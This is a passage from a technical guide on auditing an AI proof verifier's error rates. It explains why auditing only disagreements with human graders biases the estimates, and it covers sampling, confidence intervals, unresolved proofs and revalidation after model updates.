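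The verifier accepts 20 + 15 = 35 of the 475 invalid proofs, a false acceptance rate of 7.4%. It rejects 10 + 30 = 40 of the 525 valid ones, a false rejection rate of 7.6%. Of the 520 solutions it would let through to students, 35 (6.7%) are invalid.

### What happens if the audit covers only disagreements

Auditing only the 120 disagreements means assuming that the shared verdicts on the other 880 proofs are correct. The developer would treat all 480 joint acceptances as valid and all 400 joint rejections as invalid, and would count 400 + 15 + 50 = 465 apparently invalid proofs, of which the verifier accepted 15.

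| | Graders' labels, no audit | Audit of disagreements only | Audit that includes agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's false acceptance rate | 40/440, or 9.1% | 15/465, or 3.2% | 35/475, or 7.4% |
| Verifier's false rejection rate | 80/560, or 14.3% | 30/535, or 5.6% | 40/525, or 7.6% |
| Verifier's accuracy | 88% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| Graders' accuracy | 100% by assumption | 92.5% | 89.5% |

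The audit of disagreements misses the 20 invalid proofs that both sides accepted, which are more than half of the verifier's false acceptances. In this case, the audit also makes the estimate worse, since 3.2% is further from 7.4% than the unaudited figure of 9.1%.

Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, explain that when a new test detects more infections than the reference test, many infected people will test positive on the new test and negative on the reference. Counting all of those results as errors would understate the new test's accuracy, so researchers retest the disputed specimens. A developer whose verifier might be more accurate than the graders has the same reason to recheck disagreements.

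Retesting only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, because nobody retests the cases where the two already agree. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. If the developer tossed a coin for each of the 120 disputed proofs and changed the graders' label whenever the coin favoured the verifier, agreement would rise from 88% to about 94%.

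The FDA guidance gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and the comparison test agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong about seven of them. Retesting only the nine patients on whom the tests disagree raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test actually misses seven of the 51 cases, but the revised table shows it missing only one of 46.

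*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is. Green and colleagues partly defended the method, arguing that its estimates of specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, are typically less biased than those from a comparison with culture. Hadgu (2001) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis*, whose subtitle calls the method "biased" and "unscientific". Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) showed in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that retesting never lowers the estimates, but that either the original or the revised ones can be closer to the truth.

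*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because it is biased. The practice persists in milder forms. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive agreement rose to 95.3% after 62 disputed results were retested. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handles the problem better. An independent laboratory retested the disputed specimens without knowing the original results, and the study reported the retest results separately without changing the main figures.

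Auditing the disagreements is a good way to tell whether the verifier or the graders are more accurate. When both give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so agreements don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Of the 120 disputed proofs, the verifier is right on 25 + 50 = 75 and the graders on 45. That difference of 30 proofs is 3% of the full set, and both audits in the table show the same 3-point gap. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 75 to 45 would occur less than 1% of the time. The verifier is therefore probably more accurate than the graders on this kind of proof, but the disagreements alone cannot show how accurate either is.

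### How uncertain the result is

Almost all the uncertainty about the false acceptance rate comes from the 48 sampled joint acceptances. The auditors found two invalid proofs among them, or 4.2%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for this rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 14%, so the full set of 480 joint acceptances could contain anywhere from about 2 to 68 invalid proofs.

If J is that number and the other groups stay at their estimates, the verifier's false acceptance rate is

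(J + 15)/(J + 455).

The estimated rate of 7.4% is below the developer's limit of 10%, but the interval runs from about 4% to 16%, so the data do not yet support the claim.

The joint rejections have much less effect on the false acceptance rate. One valid proof in a sample of 40 gives an interval from about 0.1% to 13%, which is also wide. But the verifier rejected all of these proofs, so they affect the false acceptance rate only by changing the total number of invalid proofs. Moving from one end of the interval to the other changes that rate only from 7.2% to 8.1%. It changes the false rejection rate from about 6% to 15%, however, so a developer who worries about rejecting good solutions should audit more joint rejections.

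A simpler calculation, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, works poorly when a sample contains two errors. With only the audit's uncertainty included, it gives a lower limit of about 2.4% for this set of proofs. That is impossibly low, because the auditors have already confirmed 17 false acceptances, which is at least 3.6% of the invalid proofs.

### Where to spend more audit effort

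The best use of further audits depends on three things: how many proofs a group contains, how uncertain each proof's status is, and how much one changed label would move the rate. If every audit costs the same, the number of audits for a group should be roughly proportional to

N × √(r(1 − r)) × d,

where N is the size of the group, r is the share of its proofs that are invalid, and d is the change in the error rate when one proof's label changes. For the false acceptance rate, this formula recommends about 19 audited joint acceptances for every audited joint rejection. For the false rejection rate, it recommends about eight joint rejections for every joint acceptance. Since r comes from only a few errors, these ratios are rough, and the developer should recalculate them as results come in.

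If the developer audits another 100 joint acceptances and finds four more invalid, for a total of six in 148, the interval for the false acceptance rate narrows from 4–16% to about 5–11%. Auditing 100 joint rejections instead would hardly narrow it. The upper end is still slightly above the claimed maximum of 10%, so the developer should continue the audit, improve the verifier or make a weaker claim.

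The developer could also have saved effort on the 80 proofs that only the graders accepted. Since the verifier rejected all of them, auditing a random 20 would have been enough to estimate its false acceptance rate. The other 60 audits could then have gone to proofs that both the verifier and the graders accepted, increasing that sample from 48 to 108. But this would have made the estimate of the false rejection rate less precise and weakened the comparison with the graders.

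Sorting proofs by whether the verifier agrees with an imperfect reference, then sampling from each group, can reduce the number of audits needed. In an example by Hawkins and colleagues, 3,000 patients take a new test and an imperfect reference test. A perfect but expensive test then checks 200 patients from each of the four combinations of results. The new test appears to detect 90% of cases when compared with the imperfect reference, but 95.6% when the perfect test's results are weighted by the size of each group. These 800 checks estimate the detection rate about as precisely as 1,450 checks on patients chosen without sorting.

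### An acceptance rule and what it could miss

In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 253 exercises from a textbook on randomised algorithms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each proof and answered only "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect. Under the researchers' rule, human reviewers would check a random 20% of these verdicts. If the reviewers disagreed with at most 20% of the sample, the researchers would keep all the verdicts. Otherwise, they would rerun the evaluation.

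This rule has an advantage over discrepant analysis because a random sample of verdicts includes acceptances and rejections that nobody has disputed. But a verifier can stay within a limit on overall disagreement and still have a high false acceptance rate. Excluding attempts listed as failed, the chapter-by-chapter results add up to 800 verdicts, of which 529 are acceptances. A 20% sample would contain 160 verdicts, about 106 of them acceptances, and the rule would allow up to 32 disagreements. If all 32 were false acceptances, the verifier would pass despite accepting 37% of the 86 proofs in the sample that the reviewers found invalid.

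Satisfying the rule is also weak evidence that the models are ranked correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 168 accepted proofs, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 157. A net change of 11 verdicts would erase Claude's lead, and a 20% error rate across the benchmark would mean 160 wrong verdicts. Claude also judged its own proofs. If it missed its own mistakes more often than the other models' mistakes, its score would be too high, even if the overall disagreement stayed within the limit. The rule does not require reviewers to check each model's error rate separately.

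Two other features make the rule easier to pass. The reviewers saw the verifier's verdict along with the problem and the proof, so the verdict could have influenced them. The rule also sets no limit on reruns. A verifier that reviewers would disagree with on 22% of all proofs has about a 30% chance of passing with one sample of 160. Its chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be about 66%, if each rerun used new verdicts and a new sample and the underlying disagreement rate stayed the same.

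A developer can learn much more from the same human reviews by using them to correct the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers found 15% of Claude's accepted proofs invalid and 5% of its rejected proofs valid. Claude had 168 accepted and 79 rejected proofs, so its corrected score would be

(168 × 0.85 + 79 × 0.05)/253 = 58%,

compared with the published 66.4%. A 20% sample includes only about 50 of Claude's proofs, so this correction would have a wide interval. The interval would at least show readers which differences between models are too small to trust.

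### Proofs that the audit cannot settle

Some audits will end without a verdict. A proof may cite a result nobody can locate, or the auditors may run out of time. Leaving these proofs out amounts to assuming they are like the ones the auditors could settle, but they are probably harder. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* gives a similar warning about dropping patients whose condition researchers did not verify.

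Suppose that of the 48 sampled joint acceptances, the auditors had found 43 valid and 2 invalid and left 3 undecided. The developer should calculate the false acceptance rate twice:

- If all three are valid, the estimate is still 35/475, or 7.4%.
- If all three are invalid, there are an estimated 50 invalid joint acceptances, and the rate is 65/505, or 12.9%.

Dropping the three undecided proofs would give 7.6% and hide how much they could change the result. Their effect is large because each represents ten proofs, so any extra time is best spent on deciding them. If they remain undecided, the developer should report both 7.4% and 12.9%. This range would be wider if it included sampling error.

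The FDA guidance suggests a similar double calculation when a test itself gives an unclear result. If the verifier times out or returns "unsure", a developer can count these cases first as acceptances and then as rejections. If the system that uses the verifier always blocks such proofs, it is simpler to count them only as rejections.

The standard that the developer wrote down at the start should settle disputes about missing detail in a proof; more checking won't. If the standard doesn't settle them, the developer should report the disputed proofs separately from those whose validity is unknown.

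Logically undecidable statements are easier to deal with. If mathematicians have shown that a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, any supposed proof of it from those axioms is invalid, assuming the axioms are consistent.

### Topics without formal libraries

When Lean's library lacks the definitions a proof needs, the developer can still check parts of the proof. Sorani and colleagues rank the methods by how much they can be trusted, from numerical checks through computer algebra to formal proof. Computer algebra software manipulates formulas exactly, so the developer can use it to confirm a long identity in a proof without formalizing the whole argument.

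Partial checks can be misleading, however. The Ramanujan Challenge problems involved formulas that anyone could test numerically. Among submissions whose code only did numerical checks, reviewers judged 6% of the prose proofs correct, since a formula could pass the test even if the argument for it was wrong. Among submissions that used Lean, they judged 49% of the prose proofs correct when the code had no unproved assumptions or placeholders, and 11% when it did. An auditor can formalise the doubtful part of a proof and assume the rest, but should list every assumption and have someone check each one.

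Adversarial review will be the strongest method available for many proofs in these topics. The developer can estimate its reliability by adding proofs with planted errors to the auditors' list. If the auditors miss three of 30 such errors, they probably miss at least 10% of the natural ones, which tend to be harder to spot. The two invalid proofs they found among the 48 joint acceptances would then be an undercount.

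The developer should draw a separate sample for each major topic and report the results by topic. Otherwise, a low error rate in number theory, where formal translation is often feasible, could seem to apply to a field where nobody has tested the verifier properly. When no accepted standard for the truth exists, the FDA guidance recommends reporting "percent agreement" instead of accuracy. The developer should do the same for topics where the audit amounts to a second opinion from similar experts.

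### Repeating the validation after a change

A new model can behave very differently in an otherwise identical system. When Sorani and colleagues ran their grading pipeline with three models, its verdicts on prose proofs matched the human verdicts 71.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 62.8% with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 55.5% with GPT-6 Luna.

The developer doesn't always have to repeat the whole validation after a change of model. Suppose a new version of the verifier judges the same 1,000 solutions and disagrees with the old one on 30. Wherever the two versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so auditing those 30 solutions is enough to find the difference in accuracy. If the new version is right on 22 and the old one on 8, the new version makes 14 fewer mistakes, and the estimated accuracy rises from 92.5% to 93.9%. The uncertainty about the original 92.5% remains, because the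 new version may still make most of the old mistakes.

Rerunning the new version on the 208 audited proofs is less reliable. If it rejected the two invalid joint acceptances and changed nothing else, its estimated false acceptance rate would fall from 7.4% to 3.2%, because those two sampled proofs represent 20. That improvement could be real or due to which proofs happened to be sampled. If the developer had adjusted the prompt after reading those two proofs, the lower figure could not be used to estimate the rate on new proofs.

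The validation needs a fresh sample of proofs when the developer has used the old ones to improve the verifier, when a different model writes the proofs, or when the verifier moves to a new topic or purpose. A stronger prover may make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to detect, which can raise the false acceptance rate even if the verifier has not changed.

Companies can also update a model without changing its name, so the developer should keep some audited proofs private and run the verifier on them regularly. A few verdicts will normally change from run to run. If clearly more change than did between repeated runs of the original version, the developer should audit the changed verdicts and stop relying on the old error rates until the audit is finished.
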